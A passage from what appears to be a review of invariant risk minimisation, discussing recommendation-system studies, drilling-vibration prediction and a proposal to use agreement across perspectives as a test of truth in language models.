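The TMall results also suggest that a very small environment can hurt performance. The dataset's 41,738 users made 1.8 million views but only 1,996 additions to carts, and the system gives every behaviour equal weight when combining them. Leaving out the cart data raised the hit rate from 0.1549 to 0.1895, a larger gain than V-REx had provided. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the weak link between carts and purchases, since only 0.12% of purchases had a matching cart addition. But with so few additions, that figure could not have exceeded 0.7%, so the cause may instead be the small amount of cart data.

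Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *User Invariant Preference Learning for Multi-Behavior Recommendation*, varied the number of environments, which is rare in applied work. They started with one environment for each of three or four behaviours, then added one for every combination, such as views and purchases together. This raised the number of environments from three to seven, or from four to 15. The extra environments improved recommendations on all four data sets, which covered shopping, business reviews and films.

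This result can be reconciled with the experiment in which Lin and colleagues split coloured digits into more and more groups and IRM got worse. Splitting leaves less data in each group, whereas a combined environment contains at least as much data as any of its parts. Neither procedure adds new conditions. The extra environments also give the system more user profiles to add together, so its improvement may have little to do with invariance.

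The method is also only loosely related to IRM. Yan and colleagues start from IRMv1 but replace the gradient penalty with an ordinary prediction loss. This loss trains the system to use what it learns about a user in one environment to predict that user's behaviour in all the others. This amounts to ERM on every pair of environments, with no term that compares them. Removing the loss lowered the hit rate by 2% on Taobao, by 22% on the film data, and by amounts in between on the other two data sets.

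Both studies test the system on later purchases by users already in its training data, and purchases are one of the training environments. The results therefore show that these methods can help to filter out misleading signals, but not that they help in a new environment. Hit rates for the same method also differ between teams. Yan and colleagues report 0.1328 on Taobao and 0.1434 on TMall for their method, while Cai and colleagues, who ran it as a baseline, report 0.1225 and 0.1484. Small differences in how the teams prepared the data may explain this, but the Taobao difference is nearly as large as the gain from V-REx on that data set.

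### Predicting vibrations in oil wells

Drilling provides a clearer test of generalisation, because a company needs predictions for wells it has not drilled before. A drill bit can stick and then suddenly spin much faster than the motor at the surface, which damages equipment. Sensors near the bit can detect this motion, but they are expensive and their data are hard to transmit in real time. In *Domain Generalization for Time Series*, Yahia, Figliuzzi and colleagues (2026) used one-minute sequences of surface measurements to predict the severity of this motion.

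Six training wells each served as an environment, and three wells from other drilling fields were used for testing. Each training well supplied between 15,147 and 255,687 sequences. Training used batches of 2,048, so even the smallest well would contribute about 59 sequences to an average random batch, far more than the eight examples per group in many of the WILDS runs.

The table shows prediction error averaged over five runs, using a measure that allows for small differences in timing. The adversarial method matches features across wells, as Ganin and colleagues did across domains. The last column shows the error of the baseline model after further training on the first 10% of labelled data from the test well.

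| Test well | Baseline | IRM | Adversarial | Baseline with further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.136 | 0.120 | 0.122 | 0.110 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.080 | 0.075 | 0.060 |
| 3 | 0.107 | 0.100 | 0.097 | 0.100 |

IRM's error was 8.4% lower than the baseline's on average, and the adversarial method's was about 11% lower. Yahia and colleagues also report that their approach detected 60% of severe episodes, compared with 20% for the baseline. Detecting severe episodes matters more to a drilling crew than the average error, since they do the most damage.

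IRM's penalty may not explain all of the improvement over the baseline. The baseline passes its features directly to a single output unit, while the IRM and adversarial models have several extra layers. Yahia and colleagues also chose the main settings by tuning the adversarial model. A fair test would train the IRM network with the penalty weight at zero, but they did not report one. The best of the five weights they tried was 1, the same low value that most of the WILDS searches selected.

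Further training on the new well made the baseline better than IRM on two wells and equal to it on the third. This training took about a minute and a half, but it needs labelled measurements from the bit, which the company hoped to do without. As in the hospital studies, an invariance method is most useful where such data are unavailable.

### Agreement between sources as a sign of truth

In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), who co-wrote the 2019 IRM paper, extends the idea of invariance from prediction to truth. Language models learn to produce probable text, but a statement can be probable merely because people repeat it. If the claim that Berlin is the capital of France appeared often enough in the training text, a model would learn to repeat it. A person would check whether newspapers, encyclopaedias and teachers agreed. Lopez-Paz argues that such invariance across sources is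 a better mark of truth than probability, and draws on philosophers and physicists who define objective facts as those that stay the same from every point of view.

He concedes that the evidence of IRM improving on ERM "was limited". One reason he gives is that a label contains too little information to show which features a classifier used. A language model can write out its reasoning, which might reveal that it identified a waterbird from the water in the background. This helps only if the written reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer.

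In the proposed procedure, a language model lists perspectives that might change the answer to a question, then answers from each of them. For a set of symptoms, these might be a rheumatologist's, a haematologist's and an endocrinologist's. The model then extracts what the answers have in common, or declines to answer if they share nothing. Developers could also train the model on the result. The paper reports no experiments, so there is no evidence yet that this works better than existing methods, such as taking a majority vote over repeated answers to the same prompt.

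Choosing environments is as difficult here as in IRM. Perspectives generated by one model are not independent sources, and Lopez-Paz notes that they cannot expose an error that runs through all the model's training text. Other models, document searches or experiments would provide more independent checks. Real sources can also copy one another, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it appears.

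Lopez-Paz also warns that comparing too many perspectives could leave an answer with no content. Random variation makes this worse, much as it does when IRM has few examples per group. Suppose a model gives the correct answer nine times in ten, whatever the perspective. If the procedure took one answer from each perspective and required them all to agree, all the answers would be correct only 35% of the time with ten perspectives, and 0.5% of the time with 50. The correct answer would look unstable even though the perspective had no effect on it. Taking several answers from each perspective would make it possible to distinguish random variation from a real difference between perspectives.
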